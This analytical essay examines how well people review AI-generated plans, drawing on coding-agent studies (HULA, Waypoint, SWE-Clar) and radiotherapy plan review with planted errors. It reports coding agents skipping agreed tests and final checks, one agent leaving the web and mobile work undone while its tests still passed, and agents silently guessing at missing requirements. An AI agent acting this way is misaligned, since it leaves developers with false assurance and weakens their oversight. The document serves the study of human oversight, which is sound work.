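Takerngsaksiri and colleagues say the planning-stage figures suggest that HULA is generally effective at generating plans. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* also presents the 82% figure as a measure of performance.

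The researchers counted a plan as approved if the engineer went on to the coding stage, even after rewriting half the plan. They counted anyone who stopped as having dropped out, whether the plan was bad or the engineer left for an unrelated reason. The 82% is therefore not the share of plans that were right as HULA drafted them.

Even a cleaner figure would be hard to interpret. Let p be the share of plans that are sound and, as in the previous section, let q be the probability that the reviewer rejects an unsound plan and f the probability that they reject a sound one. Then

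approval rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − q)

One number cannot determine three unknowns. The reviewers in this table are invented, and all of them approve 82% of plans:

| Reviewer | Sound plans (p) | Unsound plans rejected (q) | Sound plans rejected (f) | Unsound share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good planner | 90% | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| Lenient, with a poor planner | 50% | 36% | 0% | 39% |
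| Rejects at random | 50% | 18% | 18% | 50% |

Felder and colleagues likewise note that approval of a HULA plan does not by itself establish how carefully anyone reviewed or understood it.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues surveyed 109 Atlassian engineers who had completed the HULA workflow at least once. 62% agreed that HULA had picked the files they would have picked, but only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the issue, and 36% that the changes matched how they would have approached it. Many of the others were probably neutral, since the researchers report little disagreement about the planning stage. Still, all 109 had gone past a plan to the code at least once. They may have approved the plan mainly to see what code HULA would write, which is reasonable when the next step requires no effort and changes nothing.

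The researchers had also tested HULA without human help on 369 issues that Atlassian had already completed. It named exactly the right files for 15% of them, compared with 84% on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of well-described issues from open-source projects. Atlassian's issues involved more programming languages and more files. They were also much shorter, with a median of 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 295. The researchers suggest the issues are shorter because teams like Atlassian's share knowledge in meetings and chats, so an issue may be a single line that colleagues understand.

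In live use, engineers could add information missing from the issue, and 14 survey participants complained about the effort this took. This added context may partly explain why results were poor without people but the approval rate was high with them. Engineers may also have chosen simple issues, as Atlassian says they do, and may have approved too easily. A count of the edits engineers made before approving would help separate these explanations, but the researchers do not list it among their measures.

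The later stages do not show whether the approved plans were sound. Only 56 of the 433 approved plans (13%) led to a merged change, but the fault may have been in the code rather than the plan. Engineers could also move HULA's code to a separate branch and work on it there. Judging how reliable an approval is requires knowing independently which plans were sound.

### Whether using agents makes people worse reviewers

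Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that shallow review will get worse. They apply to AI agents what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about the situation when they have to step in. Catching an agent's mistakes takes skill at the task, awareness of what is going on and a willingness to think critically. People keep these abilities by doing the work, so the authors argue that overseeing an agent that does the work instead weakens the abilities oversight requires.

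Companies could create a feedback loop if they treat approvals as a sign of success and train their agents accordingly. Approvals from tired reviewers would then reward plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, and reviewers would find even less to object to. This could happen without anyone wanting worse oversight, if people assumed that approved plans had been reviewed carefully. HULA's figures show how naturally people make that assumption.

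The argument is plausible, but there is only limited evidence for its central step, that using agents erodes reviewers' skills. The most relevant evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite is an observational study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, before and after they began working with AI. The study did not use random assignment, so something else that changed over the same period could explain a decline. Spotting a polyp on a screen is also rather different from noticing what a software plan lacks. They also cite an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but connectivity does not measure how many errors a person will later find.

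The rest of the evidence is mostly testimony, from posts by people who found supervising AI tedious or hard to concentrate on, and from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that of Mitchell and colleagues. The interviewed developers described a growing distance from their code. One spent "quite a bit of time" trying to change something like a font size in a program that the agent had written. Another compared reading agents' code to reading somebody else's handwriting. A colleague's unfamiliar code would provoke the same complaints, so they do not show that anyone had become a worse programmer.

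Felder and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers approve more and comment less with repeated exposure to agents' pull requests. An erosion of reviewers' ability to read plans would produce that pattern, but so would better agents, or reviewers who had correctly learned that the agent was usually right. Felder and colleagues do not report that any of their interviewees had lost this ability. The reasons they report for accepting a half-understood plan are that the developer could undo the change or expected to inspect the result. If those were the real reasons, developers would read plans more closely when the changes were harder to undo, and retraining would make little difference.

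Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a result for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions as it works. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are reasons to expect adaptation to be difficult, but they are not evidence that it is failing. Testing that would require giving the same reviewers comparable plans with planted errors before and after months of working with agents, and comparing them with a group that kept writing its own code.

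Bainbridge's irony covers the loss of both skill and context, but for reviewing plans, the loss of context may matter more. A developer who writes code by hand learns the project's conventions and constraints by running into them and by asking colleagues why something failed. Consistent with this, Kumar and colleagues found that developers who had made more than ten commits (recorded changes) to the project in the previous four months supplied expert knowledge in 70% of their prompts for code changes, compared with 48% for other developers. The most active contributors may also differ in other ways. But if agents make most of the commits, a team's reviewers could keep their programming skill and still no longer know anything about the project that the agent doesn't.

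Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' output, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse. Such tests would help measure whether skill is declining, but they would miss the loss of context that only the reviewer had. Their proposal that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI is more promising for preserving that context, because developers would sometimes have to read the other team's wiki. It would also keep them in practice.

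## An experiment with plans that state their assumptions

A developer who skims an ordinary plan cannot easily tell which steps the agent based on what it found in the code and which it based on guesses. Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a Visual Studio Code extension, to make the guesses easier to find, and compared it with the built-in plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Participants asked for more changes with Waypoint and felt more ready to approve the plan, but they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan.

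### From draft to approval

With Waypoint, the agent saves its plan as a file in the repository, so the plan is still available after the session ends. The plan opens with the expected result and what is out of scope. The agent then lists the code, documentation and external systems it inspected, and the ones it could not reach. A reviewer who sees that the agent could not reach the company wiki has a reason to think about what the wiki contains.

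The agent also lists the assumptions that matter most and tags each with its support: evidence in a named repository file, a named outside source, a check the agent will run later, or none. If the repository has no evidence for an assumption, the agent must link the assumption to a check or state what will happen if it is false.

The agent presents unusual decisions with its reasons and the alternatives it rejected. It can flag a decision that departs from the request or affects security. Each phase of the plan ends with a "gate", a list of yes-or-no criteria. For most criteria, the agent names a command to run and the result it expects. A few, such as whether a page looks right, need a person's judgement, and the agent may not tick these off. Before handing the plan over, the agent rereads the draft for unstated premises and collapses the detail that only the implementing agent needs.

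The developer can attach a comment to any passage, reject an assumption or decision, edit the text, or add and remove criteria. Anything the developer leaves alone counts as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this default because requiring a series of confirmations might bring back the habit of pressing Enter without reading. But it also makes an assumption the developer considered and accepted look the same as one the developer never read.

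In an invented example of a review round, a developer asks for a Trash folder in a bookmark manager so that people can recover bookmarks they deleted by mistake. The agent's plan includes assumption A3, that the program can keep deleted bookmarks for 30 days. Nothing in the repository specifies the period and no test could determine it, so the agent marks A3 as unsupported and notes that if it is false, the program will keep data too long. The developer remembers that the company's contracts promise to erase deleted data within 14 days. She rejects A3, explains why in a comment, and adds a criterion that the database must no longer contain a bookmark 14 days after its deletion.

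When she sends the plan back, Waypoint stores version 1 and her comments as a read-only record. In version 2, A3 gives the period as 14 days and cites the contracts, and the agent has changed the clean-up step to match. She accepts the plan. The agent writes the code, runs a test for the new criterion and attaches the output.

The agent in this example never read the contracts and only put the 30-day figure where someone who knew about them was likely to see the conflict.

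### The controlled study

Felder and colleagues recruited 16 people who regularly used coding agents, 14 of whom had five years' experience or less. Each planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager none of them knew, using Waypoint for one and a native plan mode for the other. The researchers varied the order and which feature was paired with which tool. Half the participants used Claude Code and half used Codex. One feature was a Trash folder, and the other let people arrange and pin the bookmarks in a list. Both came from unresolved requests, so that the agents could not simply reproduce a solution from their training data. Participants stopped once they had accepted a plan, and agents later implemented all 32 accepted plans without human help.

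Reviewing and revising a plan took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Participants sent plans back equally often, 21 times in each condition, but made more requests with Waypoint. The researchers split each message into its separate requests and sorted these by purpose:

| Purpose | Waypoint | Native plan mode |
|---|---|---|
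| Ask for tests, criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Correct or add software behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| Constrain how the agent builds it | 6 | 7 |
| Ask for clarification | 17 | 11 |
| Ask for more detail | 8 | 3 |
| Change the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Steer the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Endorse part of the plan | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

Requests about behaviour and verification rose from 13 to 35 with Waypoint, but people also spent more than twice as long on the review. The improvement is smaller when measured against time, from about one such request every 10 minutes to one every 8. Waypoint may have given people more to object to, which then took time to write down and revise, or people who spend 18 minutes on any plan may find more to correct. Asking some developers to spend 18 minutes on an ordinary plan would help separate these explanations. The rise in requests for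 tests is also partly to be expected, because the format puts a list of tests at the end of every phase.

Participants felt better able to judge a plan's assumptions with Waypoint, rating themselves 3.81 out of 5 compared with 3.13 without it, but the study does not show how many false assumptions they caught. The researchers planted none and did not sort requests by whether they challenged an assumption. Before splitting up the interventions made in Waypoint, the researchers counted 56 comments, eight changes to criteria, two direct edits and one request about the whole plan. The count includes no outright rejections of an assumption or decision, though some comments may well have challenged an assumption.

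### Readier to approve, with no better quiz scores

After each session, participants answered three questions from memory, two about the repository and one about how their plan met a particular requirement. Scores did not differ significantly between the conditions. Yet 15 of the 16 participants said that Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do. With Waypoint, they were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38). This difference is only modestly significant (p = 0.035), and the researchers tested many questionnaire items one by one, so chance might explain it. Fourteen participants said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes.

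Three questions are a crude test, and a developer can judge a plan's scope and assumptions without remembering how the repository works. Felder and colleagues make a similar point. But greater willingness to approve plans is an improvement only if the plans deserved approval, and the study offers little evidence on whether they did. Every implementation passed all the tests of the request's requirements, including 16 that agents produced without any plan, so the tests were too easy to separate good plans from bad ones. They also did not cover the visible interface. One implementation from a native plan passed them all even though the agent had stopped after the server code and never made the planned changes to the web and mobile versions.

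The researchers therefore also checked whether the agents had done what participants asked for during review. They traced 51 requests about behaviour, implementation choices or verification that had entered an accepted plan. Agents followed 31 of the 33 requests made with Waypoint and 11 of the 18 made with native plan mode.

Most of this gap concerns procedure. In six of native plan mode's seven failures, the agent skipped tests, final checks or step-by-step delivery. One participant had asked the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement in the request, and it did not. Waypoint instructs the implementing agent to run its checks and record the results, so we would expect it to do better here. If we count only failures in the software itself, native plan mode had one and Waypoint had two, one of which was a missing interface for restoring bookmarks. The improvement is still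 real, because an agent that skips an agreed check leaves the developer with less evidence that the work is sound.

Agents marked 161 of the 210 criteria in the Waypoint plans as complete and attached evidence. The other 49 needed a human judgement, which nobody made because participants never saw the finished work. Implementation took 21.7 minutes and cost $4.15 on average with Waypoint, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 without it. For most teams, the longer review would cost more than the extra 86 cents.

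Waypoint changes how the agent writes the plan, how the developer reads it and how the agent carries it out, so the study cannot show what the list of assumptions contributed to these results. The researchers also built the tool they tested. Participants watched a tutorial on Waypoint before using it and could probably tell that it was the new tool, which may have raised their ratings.

A more serious limitation for the question of missing context is that the researchers admitted only people who had never seen the codebase. This made the comparison fairer, since nobody started with an advantage, but it excluded anyone with inside knowledge. Participants could contribute preferences and general experience. One asked for a 30-day Trash period with a display of the days remaining, a sensible request that any email user might have made. No participant could have said that Karakeep's developers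 had tried something similar two years earlier and removed it. The study therefore tests whether the format invites corrections, which it probably does, but not whether it draws out what only an insider knows.

Felder and colleagues suggest studying developers in their own repositories, where they would review plans with real inside knowledge. A smaller experiment could give participants a page of background about an imaginary company, with the 14-day promise among a dozen irrelevant facts, and count how many of the plans they accepted still broke the promise.

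### Plausible plans and misplaced trust

An earlier experiment did include plans with known flaws. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people recruited online an assistant built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The assistant wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. About half the participants could edit the plans, while the others had to accept them as written. About half of each group could also correct the assistant as it worked. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers scored the plans from 1 to 5 and gave three of the original plans a 5.

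| Task | Flaw in the original plan | Trusted it, among people who could not edit | Original score | Average score after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 84% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | No step to look up the full card number | 84% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | Final step matches no available action | 94% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set alarms | None | 96% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
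| Book flights | None | 85% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip | None | 81% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

On average, people who could not edit the plans distrusted 13% of the flawed ones and 13% of the sound ones. In the veto model's terms, q and f were equal, so their distrust was no evidence that a plan was flawed. People also trusted the currency and flight plans about equally, although the currency plan never succeeded without editing and the flight plan succeeded at least 91% of the time. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they seemed plausible, being clearly structured and covering most of what the task required. One participant wrote that the planning was hard and that they had mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine".

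Editing helped with only one plan. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so in the currency task it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. The tutorial had explained this rule, and participants had a button for splitting a step in two. But only 10% to 13% of those who could edit the plan got both transactions done correctly, compared with none of those who could not. Knowing the rule was evidently not enough for most participants to notice that the plan broke it.

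The credit card plan had a real omission. The user had given only the last five digits of the card, and the plan had no step for finding the rest. Editing the plan did not improve its average score. But the omission may have mattered less than it seems, because the researchers scored 78% of the fully automatic runs of this plan as correct.

All three sound plans got worse on average when people could edit them. In the alarm task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% among participants who left the execution to the assistant. This matters more now that models write sound plans more often than GPT-3.5 did. Waypoint may partly avoid this problem, since its participants edited the text directly only twice and otherwise asked the agent to make the change. People who know a program well might also edit more carefully than online participants working on unfamiliar tasks.

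A plausible plan might mislead people less if it states its assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* with an agent that searches the web, although their participants reviewed finished work instead of plans. In a first study, 12 people used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Two of them noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay different prices.

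The researchers then wrote summaries of other finished tasks by hand, in three formats. One format listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions behind it. With this format, participants recognised 65% of the wrong answers, compared with 39% when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. The formats covered different tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. In a final study with 12 participants, an interface built around requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their overall accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

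The sample is small, but the pattern resembles the Waypoint results, in which reviewers became more willing to approve plans but their quiz scores did not rise. A list of assumptions can lead reviewers to think that somebody has already looked for the problems. Telling them what the list leaves out would be worthwhile, but nobody knows what is missing.

### Assumptions the agent has not noticed

An agent can usually list an assumption it has not noticed only if the assumption has left a trace in the plan or the code. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, gives the example of a login system requested without any instructions for protecting stored passwords. The model writes code that uses MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Wu calls this an implicit assumption, meaning that it is not stated in the request, the code behaves as if it were true, and another choice would have satisfied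 the request but made the program behave differently.

A model can find such an assumption afterwards, even if nothing marked it as a choice, by rereading the code and checking whether the request required each part and what alternatives would have worked. Waypoint's search for unstated premises works similarly. Wu tested the method on 180 short programming tasks and measured the results with the F1 score. This score combines the share of the reference assumptions that a model found with the share of its answers that were right, and its maximum is 1. The best combination of open models scored 0.82 for finding an assumption of the right category, such as error handling or security, but 0.66 when it also had to name the right decision.

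These models are no longer current, and newer ones would probably score higher. A deeper problem is that another model, GPT-4o, wrote the reference list. Two developers checked 109 of the 676 assumptions that remained on it, after removing two invalid ones, but do not seem to have added any that GPT-4o had missed. An assumption that every model missed would therefore not lower any score.

Some assumptions leave a trace that doesn't help in finding them. When the developer's plan broke a network rule in another team's wiki, the agent had assumed that the network would allow the connection. The agent could have listed that assumption, but it could equally have listed that the server had enough disk space, that the licence permitted the use and that the supplier would stay in business. Such a list has no natural end, as Garfinkel's students discovered, and nearly everything on it would be true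 and not worth reading. The agent could not have picked out the false assumption without reading the wiki page. It can better estimate how much would go wrong if an assumption were false, because much of that is visible in the code. Waypoint's rule that the agent must state the consequences of an untested assumption is therefore sensible.

An agent can also ask. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on real freelance software jobs and removed some of the requirements from each request. Before starting work, the agent could put as many questions as it liked to a simulated client that had the full requirements. The researchers compared three conditions for two of the smaller models:

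| Share of tasks completed | No questions | Questions allowed | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. This large gain suggests that the agents could recognise much of what they lacked. They still did much worse than they did with full requirements, even though they were told to ask and the client was always available. Some of the shortfall came from misunderstanding. Across all nine models, agents gave wrong answers on 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks after asking questions, but the researchers did not test it with full requirements, so its gap is unknown.

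Without such instructions, agents may not stop to ask. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode incomplete instructions for operating software systems, and found that the missing details mainly led the agents to guess rather than fail. A failure would at least have made the gap visible. An agent that rereads its plan may not notice the guess either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that coding agents asked to review work barely distinguish correct work from incorrect work, and that a mistake they overlook becomes the basis for later changes. That study concerned code, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on an agent to check its own plan.

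Listing the sources it could not reach is easier for the agent. It can write "other teams' wikis: no access" without guessing which page matters or what is on it. The developer does the guessing, and one who has worked with the other team may remember the network rule. But the agent can list only sources that it has some sign of, so the list will not cover a constraint that only a colleague knows.

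## Reviewing automatically generated radiotherapy plans

Unlike most of the software researchers, radiotherapy researchers have planted errors in automatically generated plans and asked qualified staff to review the plans much as they would at work. In one experiment, they also counted false alarms. The reviewers in that experiment could not reliably tell a wrong safety margin from a right one, even though they had the correct values in a document in front of them, which made their task easier than noticing a fact that nobody had written down.

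### From prescription to treatment

About half of cancer patients have radiotherapy, in which beams of radiation damage the tumour. Planning starts with a CT scan. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021) describes how clinics should divide the work that follows. A radiation oncologist, the physician in charge, writes a prescription stating the part of the body to treat, the total dose and the number of sessions. For prostate cancer this might be 60 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) in 20 sessions. On the scan, the oncologist also outlines the clinical target volume, which is the tumour and any nearby tissue that may contain cancer cells.

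The target shifts slightly between sessions because patients settle differently on the couch and organs such as the bladder fill and empty. The planner therefore enlarges the target's outline by a margin of a few millimetres to form the planning target volume (PTV), then arranges the beams so that the PTV receives the prescribed dose while nearby organs stay below their dose limits.

Several people check the plan before treatment. The physician reviews the outlines and the dose. A medical physicist confirms that the plan agrees with the prescription and that the machine can deliver it. The radiation therapists, who position the patient and run the machine, then check the plan themselves. Xia and colleagues deliberately put critical items, such as the prescription, on both the physicist's and the therapist's lists.

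Software can now draw the outlines and arrange the beams by itself, but a person still has to enter the prescription, the areas to treat and the margins.

### Facts that the scan does not show

A task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine has catalogued what can go wrong. Ford, Conroy and Dong, in *Task Group No. 275*, count 112 high-risk failures that bear on the first review of an ordinary external-beam plan. Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes*, compared 46 of the group's high-risk failures with the checks in their own department in New York, and found five that those checks did not adequately cover:

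- Staff do not pass on that the patient has had radiation before, has a pacemaker or is pregnant.
- The clinic treats an area again without knowing it, because the old records are lost, incomplete or in another country.
- The radiotherapy team does not coordinate with the patient's surgeons or other doctors.
- A covering physician who does not know the case, or one in a hurry, reviews the plan incorrectly.
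- Nobody asks for a patient's pacemaker to be monitored during treatment.

Nearly all of these cases involve missing context. If another hospital still has the old treatment records, the information exists but has not been read. If the records are gone, somebody has to ask the patient, whose memory may be the only source.

Even when something is visible on a scan, a reviewer may need another record to identify it correctly. In the American Society for Radiation Oncology's *Case Study 12*, a nurse noted that a patient had a pacemaker, but nobody followed up. During planning, someone mistook the device on the images for a breast expander, an implant used in reconstructive surgery. A radiation oncologist approved the plan. The physicist's check revealed the problem, and the clinic had to reschedule the treatment.

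Other facts change what a good plan would be. In a published debate, Cardenas, Harms and Wang (2026), *Parallel/Opposed*, the physicist Joseph Harms gives the example of a patient with interstitial lung disease, which scars the lungs. For this patient, sparing healthy lung may matter more than sparing the organs that usually come first. A system that applies the same priorities to everyone could produce a plan that meets every standard limit but is wrong for this patient.

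Staff are good at noticing that a fact is missing when the clinic has a form for it. Riegel and colleagues also reviewed two years of their department's incident reports. The most common relevant incident was a missing pregnancy form, and staff caught 164 of the 166 cases by the time of the planning scan. The department had no such routine for earlier radiation and received few reports about it, which could mean either that few errors happened or that few people noticed them.

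### A wrong margin in a consistent plan

Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, studied what happens when somebody enters the wrong value. They used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, which their group at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas is developing for clinics in poorer countries. The prototype produced plans for 20 men who had already been treated for prostate cancer. The researchers chose ten for their unusual anatomy, so that reviewers would have other problems to find.

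The written directive for these plans called for 60 Gy to the prostate, with a margin of 4 mm towards the back and 6 mm in every other direction. The researchers deliberately entered different values for five plans. Three had a 3 mm margin all round, one had a prescription of 66 Gy, and one had both errors.

The software had no access to the directive. Given a margin of 3 mm, it drew a PTV that was too small and aimed the beams at that. One of the dose goals was that at least 98% of the prostate PTV should receive 57 Gy or more, which is 95% of the prescription. The researchers measured the dose reaching 98% of each target in the plans with wrong margins, first on the PTV the software had used and then on the one the directive required. These are the medians:

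| Target | Goal | PTV the software used | PTV the directive required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 57.0 Gy | 59.0 Gy | 56.2 Gy |
| Seminal vesicles | 44.65 Gy | 46.2 Gy | 43.6 Gy |
| Pelvic lymph nodes | 44.65 Gy | 44.9 Gy | 41.8 Gy |

The beams are the same in both columns, and only the outline differs. A reviewer who checks the plan against its dose goals will see it pass every time, because the software calculates coverage using the same wrong outline it used to aim the beams.

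The missing dose is at the edge of the correct PTV. The shortfall has little or no effect on the patient on days when the prostate lies exactly where it did during the scan, but the margin is there to cover the prostate on days when it has moved.

Five medical physicists from the same institution reviewed all 20 plans in their usual software. They had the directive, with the correct doses and margins. The researchers left out the form on which somebody had entered the wrong values, because they assumed busy reviewers often would not look at it. Nobody told the physicists that the study was about margins.

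The physicists did fairly well on prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. The abstract gives their detection rate for wrong prescriptions as 80%. According to the results, four of the five physicists found the wrong prescription in the first ten plans, and three found those in the second ten. The text counts two wrong prescriptions in the second ten, but the paper's list of inputs shows only one. If the list is right, the five physicists had 10 chances in total to catch a wrong prescription and caught 7, or 70%. If there were two, the 80% figure is correct only if the other two physicists each found one of them.

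Margins went much worse. Two physicists never commented on them and so missed all four errors. The other three found all four, but they also flagged many of the 16 plans whose margins were correct. The paper gives their specificity, from which the other figures follow:

| Physicist | Wrong margins found | Correct margins flagged | Specificity | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
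| A | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 13% | 22% |
| B | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 31% | 27% |
| C | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 63% | 40% |
| D and E | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 | 100% | – |

Since 20% of the plans had a wrong margin, a colleague could learn almost nothing from one of physicist A's flags. Someone who flagged 18 of the 20 plans at random would include all four errors 63% of the time. The corresponding figure is 28% for B and 4% for C, so only C's results are good evidence of an ability to tell right margins from wrong ones. Even C's flags would be of little use in a clinic where errors are rare. If one plan in a hundred had a wrong margin, about one in 38 of C's flags would be right. As in the veto model, a reviewer who catches every error can still do more harm than good, although a false alarm here may lead only to a second look.

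The difference between the two kinds of error probably comes from how the reviewer has to check them. A prescription appears on the screen as a number, so a reviewer can easily tell 66 from 60. A margin is a distance between two irregular three-dimensional surfaces, and the plan does not display it as a number. Two of the physicists measured it with an on-screen tool. The third recreated it in the review software. Different programs enlarge the same outline slightly differently, and Court and colleagues consider a discrepancy of up to a millimetre normal. The wrong margin was only a millimetre smaller than the right one towards the back of the prostate.

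The physicists' experience, which ranged from three months to ten years, made no visible difference. With five physicists, though, only a very large effect would have shown.

In the second ten plans, the researchers also added a cue to the name of each PTV, either "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin". Physicists D and E still missed every error, and the others still flagged margins labeled as standard. Perhaps the reviewers did not expect to find such information in a name. Court and colleagues conclude that the labels had no effect. This may be slightly too strong, since B's specificity rose from 13% to 50% between the two sets and C's from 50% to 75%. But each set had only eight correct margins, and the two sets contained different plans.

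As the other cue, the researchers added a reference outline with a 5 mm margin to the first ten plans, and the physicists reviewed them again. Specificity did not improve. The outline was an imperfect guide because a correct prostate PTV would lie 1 mm inside it at the back and 1 mm outside it elsewhere. One physicist who had ignored margins began to flag them in this round, but only after someone raised the issue.

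The study is small and covers one institution, one cancer and one of the successive reviews. A larger study could well change the percentages, but they would have to change a great deal before anyone could rely on this check. The physicists did review the plans with some care, and reported poor outlines, missed dose limits and a hip implant that the dose calculation had not accounted for.

All the knowledge the reviewers needed was written down. The correct margin was in the directive, and the wrong one was on the form. Review failed because two reviewers did not compare the margins and the other three had no accurate way to do so.

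Afterwards the participants discussed remedies, which the researchers list in rough order of likely effectiveness. Default margins for each clinic come first, so that staff rarely have to enter any, and a warning when somebody changes the default comes second. The group is adding both to the software. Warnings in the user guide come last, because many people don't read it. The first two remedies act before a plan exists, when a person can still compare the margin with another number. Nobody has tested them yet, and a default would not help a patient who needs an unusual margin for a reason the software doesn't account for.

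### Checklists and successive reviews

Physicists D and E might have looked at the margins if a checklist had included them. The same group at MD Anderson had already tested a checklist. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) asked eight physicists to review ten automated plans, five of which contained planted errors, in their normal way. Two weeks later, the physicists reviewed ten more with a 90-item checklist. Four-fifths of them complained that it was too long. The researchers cut it to 18 items and tested it with 14 trainees, each of whom reviewed ten plans with or without it.

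| Reviewers | Errors found without a checklist | Errors found with a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists, 90 items | 27 of 40 (68%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Trainees, 18 items | 21 of 40 (53%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

The physicists' improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but all of them used the checklist second, after they had practiced on such plans. The trainee comparison avoids this problem because the researchers randomly assigned trainees to the two groups. The trainees' improvement was similar in size but not significant (p = 0.08), and several people had dropped out of the checklist group.

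Two other features of the experiment matter more for missing context. The researchers drew both the planted errors and the checklist's additional items from the same analysis of what could go wrong with the software. The results therefore show that a checklist helps people find the problems it lists, but not what happens to other problems, which could get less attention if reviewers treat the list as complete. Nealon and colleagues also report the errors found but not the false alarms. A checklist that made everybody look at margins might have led physicists D and E to respond as physicist A did.

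Reviewers can learn from a checklist where to look, but not how to judge what they see. One of the planted errors was a target outline that did not match the prescription. Half of the physicists and none of the trainees found it without the checklist, while all of the physicists and 17% of the trainees found it with the checklist.

If a single review misses so many errors, clinics have to depend on several. Nealon and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the physicist's review alone caught 67% and 63% of errors. In the second study, the physicist's review combined with checks by physicians and therapists and a beam measurement caught 97%. Court and colleagues' figure of 70% to 80% for prescriptions is slightly higher than the single-review figures. Their result for margins is not comparable because of the false alarms.

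Such rates depend heavily on which errors researchers count. Riegel and colleagues cite a figure of 38% from the same study that gave the 67%, which refers to events that the physicist's review could have detected. In their own department, the physicist's review caught 7 of the 22 reported incidents in which a plan was poorer than it should have been. The later check of the finished plan caught 14 of 16 plans for the wrong side of the body, but only 10 of 32 with wrong beam settings. All these figures come from incident reports, so they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

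Successive reviews work well when the reviewers look at different things. The physician, for example, knows the patient's history, and the therapists have the patient in the room. The reviews add much less when everyone relies on the same wrong outline. If the PTV is too small, a physician who looks at its dose will see good coverage, just as the physicist did, and a therapist has little reason to measure it. This is a conjecture, because Court and colleagues did not test those reviews, but it is a reason not to apply the 97% figure to wrong margins.

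Riegel and colleagues' department addresses this with a daily review before planning starts. Physicians, physicists and planners from all its sites go through new prescriptions and outlines together, and 28% of cases have needed some change. The reviewers caught 61 of 83 reported errors in the target dose. The department's physicists also judged the review a sufficient check on margins, although they had no planted errors to test that with.

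Reviewers can also miss errors in the inputs. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, planted errors at three points where staff approve inputs to the Radiation Planning Assistant. Four trainee physicians compared the tool's request form with the patient's prescription and found 75% of the errors. Two did not notice that the form listed the wrong lymph nodes, and they said its layout was too dense. After the researchers redesigned the form, five new trainees found all the errors.

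Physicists had to approve the outlines, including one target from which the researchers had deleted ten slices. The gap was visible to anyone scrolling through the scan, and the software warned of large edits, but no physicist noticed it in the final version of the test. Several said they were not used to being responsible for outlines, which is normally the physician's job. One of the five therapists who reviewed scans mentioned every error aloud but got distracted and approved all the scans, and rated their confidence in having done the task correctly at 5 out of 5.

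### Choosing a plan for a real patient

All these reviewers knew that nobody would receive the treatment they were checking. A trial at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, led by Chris McIntosh and Tom Purdie, suggests that this knowledge matters. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T Researchers Examine Use of AI in Radiation Oncology* (2021), radiation oncologists compared a machine-made plan with a human-made plan for each of 100 men with prostate cancer, without knowing which was which. Half of the men had already been treated, so the choice could not affect their treatment. The others were about to start, and would receive the plan the physician chose.

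Ridley, in *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, gives the results for both groups:

| | Treatment already over | Treatment about to start |
|---|---|---|
| Physician chose the machine's plan | 83% | 61% |
| Physician rated the machine's plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |

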